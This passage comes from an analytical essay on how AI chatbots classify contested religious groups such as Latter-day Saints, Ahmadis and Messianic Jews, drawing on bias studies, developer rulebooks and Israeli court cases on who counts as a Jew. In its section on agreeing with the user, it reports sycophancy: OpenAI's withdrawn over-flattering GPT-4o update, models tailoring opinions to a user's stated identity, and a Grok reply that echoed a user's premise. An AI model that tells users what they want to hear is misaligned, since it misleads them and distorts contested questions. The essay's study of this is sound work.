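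The odds that models would support leaving atheism were 103% higher than for Catholicism, a bigger difference than for Jehovah's Witnesses. But the odds that they would support joining atheism were only 17% lower than for Catholicism. Models tended to approve of moves both into and out of atheism, whereas they approved of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses and warned against joining them.

The results for Latter-day Saints are less clear, and they appear in the paper's charts but not in its text. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports the researchers' summary that models "somewhat disfavored" Latter-day Saints, along with atheists and agnostics. Grok was among the models that leaned against Latter-day Saints. GPT's models favoured Catholics, Protestants, Jews and Muslims and disfavoured atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses, while Latter-day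 Saints were in neither group. Models therefore leaned against both of the groups that majority churches most often exclude from Christianity, but far more consistently against Witnesses than against Latter-day Saints.

An average over 20 models can hide sharp disagreement. Buddhism's average score was almost exactly balanced, although Grok 4.20, DeepSeek v3.1, GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Max strongly disfavoured it and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it. Israelsen and colleagues attributed about 30% of the variation in scores to the religions involved, about 15% to each model's general tendency to encourage or discourage any change, and another 21% to differences in how models treated particular religions. If answers to membership questions vary in the same way, researchers will have to report which side each model takes rather than give a single answer for all chatbots.

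Latter-day Saints are one of the clearest examples of such disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.1 received the same prompt from an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saint faith. Claude mentioned strong community and a clear moral framework, then raised the demands of membership, the social cost of leaving, and historical problems such as polygamy and the archaeology of the Book of Mormon. It advised talking to former members as well as devoted ones, and scored 3. DeepSeek answered as if it were a Latter-day Saint ("we believe in continuing revelation"), suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn and grow, and scored 7.

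### Whether the advice implies a view on membership

A low score for joining a group is poor evidence that a model classifies the group as non-Christian. Sikhism scored well in the study, though it is not a Christian religion. A model could also classify Jehovah's Witnesses as Christians and still advise people against joining them, just as a Catholic might warn a friend away from an unusually strict Catholic order while still considering its members Catholic.

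None of the printed answers states whether Latter-day Saints or Jehovah's Witnesses are Christians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the quoted models on the Witnesses, and its criticisms were mainly about how their organisation behaves. Its answer to an agnostic cited failed predictions for 1914, 1925 and 1975, families that separate when a member leaves, and deaths after refused blood transfusions. Its answer to a mainline Protestant described "serious red flags that go beyond normal theological differences". None of these criticisms concerns the Witnesses' rejection of the Trinity.

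GPT 5.4 came closer to judging whether Jehovah's Witnesses are Christian. Answering a Protestant who felt drawn to the Witnesses, it described them as differing from "historic Protestant Christianity" on major doctrines, listing the Trinity and the full deity of Christ first. It recommended reading "mainstream Christian critiques" alongside the Witnesses' own materials and comparing Witness teachings with early Christian belief. It did not mention that the Witnesses claim to have restored early Christianity. The judge model gave the answer a 2.

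A Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity got a 5 from the same model. GPT 5.4 mentioned the sense of continuity with the early Church as part of Orthodoxy's appeal and recommended two books by an Orthodox writer. It offered "the strongest Protestant objections to Orthodoxy" only as an optional follow-up. (Orthodoxy was not one of the 14 religions, so this pair must come from a separate run.)

GPT 5.4's comparison leans toward judging Witnesses by majority orthodoxy, but part of that can be explained more simply by the user being a Protestant, which made Protestant belief a natural thing to compare the Witnesses with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something similar for a Buddhist who was drawn to the Witnesses. It contrasted Jehovah with Buddhism's general silence about a creator, and the quoted passages don't mention the Trinity. The phrase "mainstream Christian critiques" is also ambiguous, since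 it could mean criticism of one Christian group by larger ones or criticism by Christians of a group outside Christianity. It would be hard to settle the matter without asking the model directly.

DeepSeek's reply to the agnostic is also hard to code. It wrote "we" on behalf of Latter-day Saints, so it would presumably call them Christians if asked, but this is a guess. The same model told a Catholic drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses that the two faiths differ deeply over the nature of God and the role of Jesus, and wished the user peace on whichever path they chose. That answer took no side and scored 4, so DeepSeek's enthusiastic tone about the Latter-day Saints may have been specific to that prompt, or even to that run.

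The list of religions that Israelsen and colleagues used shows how easily a list can classify groups in passing. Their table puts Catholics, evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants under "Christian", and Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and the Bahá'í faith under "Minority religions". The researchers say they added the last three to test less represented groups, so the second heading probably refers to size or visibility. Five of the six authors work at Brigham Young University, a Latter-day Saint institution. Still, anyone who took the table as a classification would conclude that Latter-day Saints are not Christians. If a chatbot had produced the same table, a strict coder might well have counted it as siding with those who exclude Latter-day Saints from Christianity.

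### How far to trust the conversion results

Israelsen and colleagues do not equate asymmetry with bias. Religions differ in how much they demand, how they affect family life and whether they seek converts, and a model may be responding to those differences. A warning about shunning, for example, could be discouraging but accurate. The researchers argue, however, that a model could reasonably support all religious changes or question all of them, and that inconsistency may itself be the problem for developers to address.

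The study is part of the work of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. The consortium's academic lead, the computer scientist David Wingate, went further than the paper on a Sinai and Synapses podcast, where he called the uneven treatment "essentially a form of bias" and said the right amount was zero. He argued that anyone could write a long list of grievances against any religion, so it is unfair for models to recite one only for some. He is probably right that such a list is always possible, but the grievances may not be equally serious or well founded, and the study doesn't measure whether they are. The paper's more cautious interpretation seems better supported by its results.

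The study's publication status and backing also call for some caution. In the same interview, Wingate said that the consortium's papers were still preprints and had not yet been submitted for peer review. According to the interviewer, the idea for the consortium came from the Latter-day Saint church. The B. H. Roberts Foundation, where one of the paper's authors works, helped to pay for the research. These facts don't discredit the results, and a researcher hoping to flatter Latter-day Saints would be unlikely to have produced them, but an independent replication would be welcome.

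The main experiment used one English prompt, and the check on alternative wordings covered only three models and four religions (atheism, Catholicism, Judaism and Jehovah's Witnesses). The result for Jehovah's Witnesses therefore has more support than the one for Latter-day Saints, which nobody has tested with other wordings.

### Tests that decide membership beforehand

Most other research on religion in language models begins with a fixed list of religions and never examines who belongs to them. An influential early example is a 2021 study of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to a summary by Israelsen and colleagues, 66% of the model's continuations of prompts about Muslims referred to violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. This was strong evidence that GPT-3 associated the word "Muslim" with violence, but the experiment could not show whether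 the model would have applied the word to an Ahmadi.

Some benchmarks exclude minorities by design. FiqhQA, a 2025 benchmark of rulings in Islamic law, covers only the four Sunni schools, so it leaves out Shia rulings. It tests whether a model knows Sunni law, not whether the model would treat a Shia or an Ahmadi as a Muslim.

SectEval, a test from March 2026, compared Sunni and Shia positions by putting 88 questions to 15 models. Several models favoured Shia answers in English and Sunni answers in Hindi. This is the best reason so far to expect that the language of a question could change what a model says about Ahmadis, but that would still need to be tested. Preferring the Sunni answer to a disputed question is very different from denying that Shias are Muslims, and a result in Hindi may not carry over to Urdu.

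*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, the companion to the conversion study, tests whether models bring up religion at all. In its survey, 1,125 American adults gave 11,250 ratings of whether they would expect some religious content in answers to ethical and personal questions. The researchers then put 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction to 27 models, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), and published results for 14. An answer earned full credit for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. Even so, models offered a religious perspective on existential questions 3% of the time, while 53% of respondents valued a religious or ethical perspective on them, according to Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026).

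The benchmark would give the same credit for suggesting a priest as for suggesting a Latter-day Saint bishop, so it can't show how a model classifies religious groups. If models seldom mention religion in everyday advice, they will seldom assign groups to religions there either. Cases where a model does so in passing should be much easier to find in answers to requests that are already about religion, such as lists of churches, summaries of a faith's history or comparisons of teachings.

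On two tests of religious fairness from the same consortium, Grok 4.20 was one of the two best models at mentioning religion and the worst at treating conversions evenly. Because a model can rank so differently on the two tests, neither ranking is a safe basis for predicting what it will say about Ahmadis or Latter-day Saints. Tests that focus on a single religion don't provide that basis either. For example, the seven prompts in The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* include "Who Is Jesus?" but nothing about who counts as a Christian.

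Part of the reason for the gap is that few people study religious bias in AI. A third paper from the consortium counted the studies of AI bias that focus on religion, but press reports of the result differ. Deseret News gives the share as less than 0.02% of over 12,800 studies, and Religion News Service as 0.2% of 12,000. The higher figure is probably right, because the lower one would mean two studies at most, and the conversion paper alone cites more than that. Even the higher figure means only about two dozen studies, across every kind of religious bias.

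Any findings may also become outdated quickly. A consortium researcher told Deseret News that each new version of Claude or Grok seems at first to have less factual knowledge about faith groups than the last. The result is unpublished and deserves little weight, but if it holds up, researchers would need to repeat any audit of membership questions with every major release.

The consortium may eventually produce such an audit. It is asking leaders of different religions which questions and answers each tradition wants AI to get right, and it plans to add them to its tests. Latter-day Saint leaders could reasonably submit "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" with the answer "yes", and Baptist leaders might want a different answer. The consortium includes both a Latter-day Saint university, Brigham Young, and a Baptist one, Baylor, so its members would have to decide which answer to mark as correct,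 or whether to accept only an answer that reports both.

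## Why a model leans towards one side

Any explanation of why a model leans one way on membership questions is partly prediction, because there are no direct measurements. The most likely causes are the training text, the developers' written rules, sycophancy and the language of the question. These should produce different patterns of answers about Latter-day Saints, Ahmadis and Messianic Jews, so an auditor could rule some of them out by comparing a model's answers across the three groups.

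### Training text

A language model learns religious labels from the words that usually surround them. The phrase "Ahmadi Muslims" appears often in news reports, and each occurrence makes the model slightly more likely to write "Muslims" after "Ahmadi". A pamphlet on how Christians should talk to Mormons makes the model slightly less likely to call Mormons Christians, because its wording separates the two groups even if it never argues that they are separate.

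If quantity were all that mattered, the lean would depend on who writes most about a group in a given language. In English, the Latter-day Saint church and its members publish a great deal, but so do their evangelical critics, so a model might well give mixed answers. English text probably favours the Ahmadis' claim, because the larger Ahmadi branch has its headquarters in Britain and publishes heavily in English, and English-language news about Ahmadis is often about their persecution and tends to use their own name for themselves. The lean on Messianic Jews is harder to predict, because Jewish organisations write against their claim and sympathetic evangelicals write for it, while even critics repeat the claim when they use the name "Messianic Judaism". These are guesses, since nobody seems to have counted the texts.

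The best evidence that training text matters is the 2021 finding that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence. GPT-3 had gone through little or no post-training, so the association almost certainly came from the text. Israelsen and colleagues also cite later research on models that developers had adjusted to correct explicit bias of this kind. The bias reappeared when prompts used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslim". Something similar could happen with questions about who belongs to a religion. Developers might train a model to attribute both views when a user asks "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" but not change how it handles lists and translations, where an auditor would still find it clearly favouring one side.

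### Wikipedia as an example

Wikipedia probably influences models more than its size suggests. According to OpenAI's published description of GPT-3, Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the text collected but about 3% of the text used in training, because OpenAI sampled it more often than ordinary web pages. The leading developers now publish much less about their training text. A chatbot can also retrieve Wikipedia articles through web search just before it answers.

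Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors must represent all the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to how common each view is in those sources, not among the public. Most Muslims may believe that Ahmadis are not Muslims, but the article's description of them would depend more on how scholars of religion and good reference works classify them. Editors also must not state seriously contested assertions as fact, which would seem to favour attributing such claims to their sources.

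Under Wikipedia's style manual, editors should call a group by the name reliable sources use most, and use the group's own name for itself only when the sources' usage is unclear. They should not put a living person in a religious category unless that person has publicly identified with the religion and it is relevant to their public life. According to the manual, the verb "claim" can also cast doubt on a statement, as in "Latter-day Saints claim to be Christians".

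Readers have asked editors on Wikipedia's discussion pages to stop calling Ahmadis Muslim, often citing Pakistan's constitution. Editors have refused, and one replied that Wikipedia is no mouthpiece for Pakistan's government. This is a good answer to the legal argument, since an international encyclopaedia has no reason to adopt one state's definition. It doesn't answer a Sunni scholar whose objection rests on the Quran rather than Pakistani law. To answer him, editors have to rely on the sourcing rule, under which the article should include his view as one that many Muslims hold.

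Editors revise the openings of the English Wikipedia articles on these three groups, but the classifications have been fairly stable. The article on The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints calls it a Christian denomination, and the one on the Ahmadiyya movement calls it an Islamic messianic movement. The article on Messianic Judaism describes a movement that combines Christian theology with elements of Judaism, and groups it with Christianity. Wikipedia's classifications therefore match how the first two groups describe themselves, but not how Messianic Jews do.

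That mixed pattern helps an audit tell apart three possible influences on a model. A model that followed self-identification would side with all three groups, and one that followed majority orthodoxy would side with none. A model that had absorbed Wikipedia's labels, or those of the scholarship behind them, would accept Latter-day Saints as Christians and Ahmadis as Muslims but deny that Messianic Judaism is a form of Judaism. Its scores on the index *D* would be positive for the first two groups and negative for the third.

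Even so, the pattern wouldn't prove that Wikipedia was the source. A model trained without Wikipedia could learn the same classifications from textbooks and other encyclopaedias, or infer them from information about each group's beliefs and history. The evidence would be stronger if the model's answers matched Wikipedia where other reference works disagree with it.

### The developers' written rules

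OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority: OpenAI's fixed rules, its system messages, the product's developer, the user, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules of an earlier version. By default, this rule requires a model to describe the significant views on a disputed matter fairly and leave out its own opinions.

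The rule seems to call for a model to say who holds each view when asked "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?", at least if the question is about doctrine. The same goes for Ahmadis and Messianic Jews, so the rule can't explain why a model would treat the three groups differently. It does leave some room for a verdict if the question is descriptive, because a model might treat "Latter-day Saints are Christians" as a plain fact about how scholars classify religions, with no competing views to balance.

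Because the rule is a user-level default, users can override it only with an explicit instruction, whereas a hint can be enough to override a guideline. A user who writes, "I'm an evangelical. Are Mormons Christians?" has given no instruction, so under the Spec the model should still describe both views. If the user asks for the evangelical case against counting Mormons as Christians, the model may give only that case. An auditor could therefore reasonably say that a ChatGPT model departed from the published rules if its verdict changed after a user merely stated their faith.

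OpenAI also says that customisation, personalisation and localisation in its own consumer products should never override anything above guideline level, except for localisation that concerns legal compliance. This exception could matter for Ahmadis, because Pakistani law forbids them from calling themselves Muslims and Pakistan has made demands of Google and Wikipedia on the subject. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used the exception in this way.

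Other rules on thezvi's list, such as those on fairness and on hateful content about protected groups, might make a model reluctant to deny in its own voice that a persecuted minority is what it says it is. If so, the effect would probably be strongest for Ahmadis. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about its formal framework for model behaviour, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that models should not pursue it autonomously. Slides by CEFE-AI (2026), the consortium behind the conversion study, quote a similar line from the Spec's December 2025 version, that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

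OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why aren't Mormons Christians?" rests on the premise that Mormons aren't Christians, which Latter-day Saints consider false and their critics consider obvious. A model sides with the Latter-day Saints if it corrects the premise and with their critics if it simply answers the question. It could avoid taking either side by pointing out that the premise is disputed.

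In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting rules, partly because it thinks narrow rules can have broad side effects. Its example is a model taught always to recommend professional help, which might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a rule never to say who counts as a Christian could make Claude evasive about religion generally. Anthropic admits that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. An explicit rule would therefore give more assurance than the constitution does that Claude will treat Latter-day Saints and Ahmadis alike.

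Under the constitution, Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested topics, choose neutral words over loaded ones and keep its opinions on divisive subjects to itself. This reticence is meant mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Like OpenAI's rule, this favours attributing views to those who hold them if the question is read as doctrinal, and may allow a verdict if it is read as descriptive.

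Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. Explaining what a teaching means to its believers doesn't count as endorsing it. If a user preparing a lesson on Sunni doctrine asks whether someone who accepts a prophet after Muhammad is a Muslim, Claude can answer no, according to that doctrine. But a user who only asks for a list of Muslim scientists hasn't stated a framework for Claude to answer within.

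It is hard to tell how far either document affects actual answers. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as intended. *SpecEval* (2025) shows how outsiders could check. It turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, collected answers from 16 models and had language models judge whether each answer followed the rules. Membership questions would fit this method well, although the judging model would have to decide whether "Yes, they are Christians" states a fact or takes a side.

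OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty when it compared the Spec with the public's preferences. It had a model rank possible answers according to the Spec, but acknowledged that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so the ranking depends on which model does it. The model's earlier training on human preferences probably also influenced how it interpreted the Spec. A rule to be objective may therefore do little to correct a model's existing lean, because the model applies the rule using its existing sense of what is contested.

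Developers also seem to measure even-handedness more in politics than in religion. Anthropic has published a test of even-handedness that covers hundreds of political stances, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than GPT-5 and Llama 4. Anthropic does not seem to have published an equivalent test on religious membership.

### Can a model avoid judging religious truth?

OpenAI said in October 2026 that AI should not become an arbiter of religious truth. Christianity Daily quotes it as saying that this role belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". In a dispute over who belongs to a religion, these are often the parties who disagree. A Latter-day Saint who calls herself a Christian is an individual, and a Catholic bishop who says she is not one is a religious leader, so OpenAI's statement gives a model no way to choose between them.

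If deciding who is a Christian counts as deciding a religious truth, a model that uses religious labels can't fully avoid doing so. A list of Christian denominations, for example, either includes Latter-day Saints or omits them. OpenAI also had to classify requests in its own analysis. The shares it gave for five religions add up to 86%, and press accounts such as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* don't explain whether it counted a question about the Book of Mormon under Christianity or in the remaining 14%.

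A narrower reading of "religious truth" is easier to satisfy. It would cover questions such as whether God restored a church through Joseph Smith, and a model could call Latter-day Saints Christians in the dictionary sense without answering them. This works fairly well for Latter-day Saints, since even the Institute for Religious Research separates the sociological sense of the word from the doctrinal one. It works less well for Ahmadis, because many Sunni scholars regard the limits of Islam as part of Islamic teaching, and for Messianic Jews, because traditional Jewish law determines who is a Jew.

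A model can follow OpenAI's statement more often when it has room to explain itself, so the statement is a reasonable aim for conversation. The model can attribute the views when someone asks directly, or add a note to a list saying which standard it used. But the statement can't be a complete rule for classification. OpenAI notes that some developers feed a model's output straight into other software, which typically requires a precise format. If a developer wants one religion for each of 10,000 biographies, the model has to write "Muslim" or something else beside Abdus Salam's name. Even if it leaves the entry blank, the software will omit him from any count of Muslims.

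### Agreeing with the user

If models are sycophantic, members of any of the three groups would hear that their group belongs, and users from a body that excludes the group would hear that the group doesn't. If a user states no faith, wording such as "Qadiani" or "the Mormon cult" might give the model a hint.

Post-training is at least part of the cause, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is strong evidence that a change in post-training can make a model more sycophantic, though the case did not involve religious labels.

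Evidence about the effect of a user's stated identity is older or less direct. In 2022 Anthropic researchers gave models short biographies of imaginary users and then asked the models for opinions. On some topics the largest models chose the answer that suited the biography more than 90% of the time. Developers have since replaced those models and tried to reduce the behaviour. The press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes an October 2025 OpenAI paper that treats amplifying a user's emotional political language as a fault to measure and reduce. FaithfulBench is the closest evidence on religion, but it tests advice rather than questions about who belongs to a religion.

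A recent incident with Grok looks like sycophancy. RELEVANT's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026) reports that on 1 October a user on X asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from a picture of Jesus among other deities. Grok returned a picture of Jesus alone, said that Jesus did not qualify as a fake god, and wrote, "I affirm that Jesus is the Son of God". The user's phrase already implied that at least some of the figures were false gods, and Grok's reply accepted this. But Grok might have affirmed the same belief to anyone, because of its training or its standing instructions. To tell which explanation is right, a user who plainly regards Jesus as one of the fake gods would have to send Grok the same picture. This was also a single reply, and the post was later deleted.

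The conversion study gives better evidence on sycophancy. Israelsen and colleagues found that most models tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed, and suggest sycophancy may be the reason. Anthropic's models were the exception, discouraging conversion on average. But the imaginary user was equally drawn to the new religion in every prompt, so sycophancy alone would have led a model to encourage someone joining the Jehovah's Witnesses as warmly as someone joining the Catholic Church. Sycophancy can explain why the scores were high overall, but the differences between religions need another cause.

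An audit can separate the two effects with simple arithmetic. Let *D*₁ be the index when the user belongs to the group and *D*₂ the index when the user belongs to a body that excludes it. Then

lean = (*D*₁ + *D*₂) / 2

following = (*D*₁ − *D*₂) / 2

The invented scores used earlier for Latter-day Saints, 0.9 and −0.7, give a lean of 0.1 and a following of 0.8. This model would have almost no side of its own and would mostly agree with whoever was asking. Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 would give a lean of 0.4 and a following of 0.1, and sycophancy would explain very little. The method assumes that both kinds of user shift the model's answers by the same amount. The auditor can check this against the score for a user who states no faith, which should be close to the lean.

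A sycophantic model can still favour one side heavily in practice. Suppose nine in ten people who reveal a faith when they ask about Ahmadis are Muslims who reject the Ahmadi claim, the rest are Ahmadis, and the scores are again 0.9 for Ahmadi users and −0.7 for the others. The average score would then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.54. An audit with equal numbers of each kind of user would give an average of 0.1 and so wouldn't detect this imbalance. The larger side usually supplies more of the users, so sycophancy will often have the same effect as deferring to the majority.

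### The language of the question

The language of a question could change the answer because the model may have learned from different text in each language, or because it may take the language as a hint about who is asking. By OpenAI's count, about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. A smaller body of text in another language might come mostly from one side of a dispute. Wikipedia articles can also differ between languages, because each edition has its own editors and its articles need not be translated from English.

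Both reasons predict that a model would be less likely to call Ahmadis Muslims in Urdu than in English, and would give a firmer "no" about Messianic Jews in Hebrew. Answers about Latter-day Saints are harder to predict, though a model answering in Greek or Russian might draw more on Orthodox critics and less on the church itself. The evidence is indirect, mainly the switch that SectEval found between English and Hindi.

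An auditor can partly separate the two reasons by using prompts in which the user's language and background would push the model towards different sides. A user could write in English and mention living in Lahore, or write in Urdu and mention belonging to an Ahmadi congregation in London. If the Urdu answers stayed the same whatever background the user mentioned, the Urdu training text would be the likelier cause. If they changed, the model would probably be adapting to the user.

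### Which causes an audit can separate

Sycophancy and language are the easiest causes to test, because an outsider can change the user's stated faith or the language and keep everything else the same. Where the product allows it, an outsider can also test the effect of web search by switching it off. If a model called Messianic Judaism a form of Christianity only with search on, it would probably be repeating its search results.

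The effects of training text, post-training and written rules are hard to separate. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, so the rules become part of the text that the model learns from. The conversion study found that models favour different religions. This may point to post-training, but developers also choose different training text, and outsiders see only the combined result.

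Comparing older and newer models would help a little in testing whether a developer's rules affect which side a model takes. In February 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that new rules would let ChatGPT discuss delicate topics on which it had usually taken a somewhat mainstream view or refused to answer. If the rules made a difference, models from before the change should decline membership questions or side with the majority more often, and later ones should more often attribute each view to the people who hold it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but said that access for outside developers was not changing at that time, so some comparisons may still be possible. But newer models are also more capable and trained on different text, so a change in their answers couldn't be attributed to the rules alone.

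Open models are probably the best place to study why a model leans towards one side. Some developers release a model both before and after post-training, and the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training text of its OLMo models. A researcher could count how often that text calls Ahmadis Muslims, see how the untuned model completes sentences about them, and then put the same questions to the finished model. If the untuned model leaned one way and the finished one attributed each view to the people who hold it, post-training would have caused the change. The result might not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers use different training text and methods.

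## Whether different answers in different cases are inconsistent

Suppose a model calls Latter-day Saints Christians and Ahmadis Muslims but says that Messianic Judaism is not a form of Judaism. This pattern matches English Wikipedia's classifications, but nobody seems to have shown it in a real model. In all three cases a small group claims a religious name and larger bodies reject the claim, so a Messianic Jew could reasonably ask why the model accepted only the other two claims.

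A good reply would have to identify a relevant difference between the cases. One may be how religions decide who belongs, since Judaism's rules are unlike those of Christianity and Islam.

### How religions decide who belongs

Some membership rules concern belief, as when an evangelical tests Latter-day Saints against the doctrine of the Trinity or a Sunni scholar asks whether Ahmadis accept Muhammad as the last prophet. Others concern a rite. In Catholic teaching, a valid baptism makes a person a Christian and stays valid even if the person later stops believing. A convert to Islam recites the declaration of faith, which is both a rite and a statement of belief. Under a rule of descent, people belong because a parent did. A person may also belong because an authority or community recognises them, which is usually what matters to a government ministry.

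The traditional Jewish rule combines descent with conversion:

*A person is a Jew if their mother is a Jew, or if they have properly converted to Judaism.*

This definition looks circular because it uses the word "Jew" to define a Jew, but the philosopher Avishai Margalit replies that it is recursive, like many definitions in mathematics (commentary in Walzer, Lorberbaum and colleagues, *The Jewish Political Tradition*, 2014). Applying it means tracing the line of mothers back to a woman who did not inherit her status. Margalit takes the first such women to be those who stood at Mount Sinai and accepted the Torah. Belief therefore matters at the start of the line and for converts, but not for anyone born a Jew. Margalit repeats another scholar's dismayed observation that the rule makes Nikita Khrushchev's grandson a Jew and the grandson of David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister,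 a non-Jew.

The word "properly" raises the question of recognition again, because Jewish movements disagree about which conversions are valid. *Boundaries of Belonging* (Pransky, 2012), a master's thesis on Israeli court cases, describes the case of Shoshana Miller, who converted within the Reform movement in the United States and moved to Israel in 1985. Officials wanted to add the word "converted" to her registration as a Jew, and the Supreme Court forbade it. The Orthodox Chief Rabbinate called Reform conversion "just a joke". In *Shas v. Director of Population Registration* (1989), the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, held that an immigrant's declaration and a conversion document from any Jewish community abroad were enough for registration. According to Verdict's *Who Counts as a Jew* (2021), conversions carried out in Israel had to be Orthodox to count for citizenship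 until a ruling that year.

Hinduism has no declaration or rite that all Hindus accept for becoming a Hindu, and Indian law does not really provide one. The Hindu Marriage Act counts Lingayats as Hindus, but Shankar IAS Parliament's *Demand for Separate Lingayat Religion*, a page for civil service candidates, points out that the Act also covers Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists. India recognises all three as separate religions. The Act therefore does little more than determine which marriage law applies to Lingayats.

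### The Rufeisen case

Israel's Law of Return of 1950 gives every Jew the right to immigrate, and citizenship follows almost automatically. The original law did not define "Jew". Oswald Rufeisen, a Polish Jew who had converted to Catholicism during the Second World War and entered the Carmelite order as Brother Daniel, applied to immigrate as a Jew. In those years he had also worked as a secretary and interpreter at a police station in the town of Mir and repeatedly risked his life to save other Jews. The Interior Ministry refused his application, and in December 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal by four votes to one, as JTA's *Israel Supreme Court Rejects Convert’s Application for Citizenship* (1962) reported.

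Justice Moshe Silberg accepted that Jewish religious law would probably still treat Rufeisen as a Jew. He wrote that he would have granted the application if the Law of Return had used "Jew" in its religious sense. But he regarded it as a secular law, whose words should have their ordinary meaning among Jews, and he thought ordinary Jews did not use the word for a Jew who had become a Christian. Justice Zvi Berinson's own convictions would have led him to admit Rufeisen, but he reached the same result as Silberg because he felt bound by the popular meaning of the word.

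Justice Haim Cohn dissented, arguing that because the law contained no objective test, anyone who declared in good faith that he was a Jew and wanted to settle in Israel should qualify. He recalled the Jews who had pretended to be Christians to stay in Catholic kingdoms. Rufeisen could have hidden his cross and entered without protest, and Cohn objected to shutting him out for being open about his faith.

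The judges considered three standards that a chatbot might also use. Rufeisen was a Jew by the religion's own rule and by self-identification, but the majority thought he was not one by common usage.

Margalit doubts that the court had common usage right. Secular Israelis, he says, readily call Karl Marx and Gustav Mahler Jews, though both were baptised Christians. He would have asked for what purpose a person counts as a Jew, since someone might count for burial but not for the quorum needed for public prayer. Margalit believes that the Law of Return exists to give asylum to people persecuted as Jews. The Nazis would have killed Rufeisen as a Jew, so for the purpose of asylum he was one.

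The court was careful to say that it was interpreting a specific law and not the meaning of "Jew", according to the catalogue entry for EHRI's *Judgement* (1963), a Holocaust research archive's record of the case. A chatbot that cited the ruling as proof that Jews who become Christians stop being Jews would overstate it, just as people overstate the Vatican's ruling on Latter-day Saint baptism.

### The Beresford case and its limits

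In 1970 Israel's parliament amended the Law of Return to define a Jew as someone who has a Jewish mother or has converted to Judaism, and who "is not a member of another religion". The amendment also extended the right to immigrate to children, grandchildren and other relatives of Jews, except people who had been Jews and had voluntarily changed their religion.

This left open whether belief in Jesus makes someone a member of another religion if they call that belief Judaism. Christianity Today's *Israel* (1979) reports that the court ruled against Eileen Dorflinger, an American with Jewish parents who had tried for three years to obtain citizenship. The fullest answer came in December 1989, when three judges ruled unanimously against Gary and Shirley Beresford, a Messianic couple from southern Africa who each had two Jewish parents and kept the Sabbath and the dietary laws.

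Two of the judges gave different reasons. Justice Menachem Elon relied on Jewish religion and history. He wrote, as JTA's *High Court* (1989) quotes him, that "those who believe in Jesus are, in fact, Christians", and that the Jewish people had decided this over 2,000 years. Justice Aharon Barak preferred a secular test based on how Jews today would see the couple, and he thought they would see the couple as members of another religion. Elon criticised Barak's approach because the answer could change with public opinion.

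The Beresfords petitioned again after they gave up missionary work and stopped attending Messianic congregations. The court dismissed this second petition in July 1992 (New Oxford Review, *When Is a Jew Not a Jew?*). According to a law firm's summary, *The “Second Beresford Case” Judgment (HCJ 265/87)*, the judges held that a person's status depends on faith and that activities are only evidence of it, because otherwise people could become Jews or non-Jews from one day to the next. In the same judgment, the court considered the case of Dawn Speakman, a girl whose Jewish mother had become a Messianic believer when Dawn was four. It held that Dawn was not a Jew under the definition but could have a relative's right to immigrate, because as a child she had not voluntarily changed religion.

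A settlement in 2008 gave more Messianic believers access to that right. Twelve of them had sued the Interior Ministry, which conceded that Messianic belief does not affect an application from a Jew's relative who is not a Jew under the law's definition. According to the notice quoted in Christianity Today's *Messianic Jews Win Citizenship Victory in Israel* (2008), the petitioners withdrew their case by consent, so the court gave no reasoned judgment, although the article calls the outcome a ruling. A year later, a lawyer for Messianic applicants told Come and See (2009) that officials still avoided handling their requests.

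Under the settlement, a Messianic believer whose father is Jewish and whose mother is not can immigrate as a relative of a Jew. A believer whose mother is Jewish usually can't, even though they have a stronger claim to be Jewish under religious law, because the state treats them as a Jew who has left Judaism.

### People and religions

Two of the hypothetical model's answers describe people ("Ahmadis are Muslims"), and the third describes a religion ("Messianic Judaism is not a form of Judaism"). This distinction makes little difference with Ahmadis, because a model that calls them Muslims would presumably also call their movement a form of Islam. With Messianic Jews, it can reverse the answer. If the model says, "Many Messianic Jews are Jews, but Messianic Judaism is not a form of Judaism," the rule of descent explains the first half.

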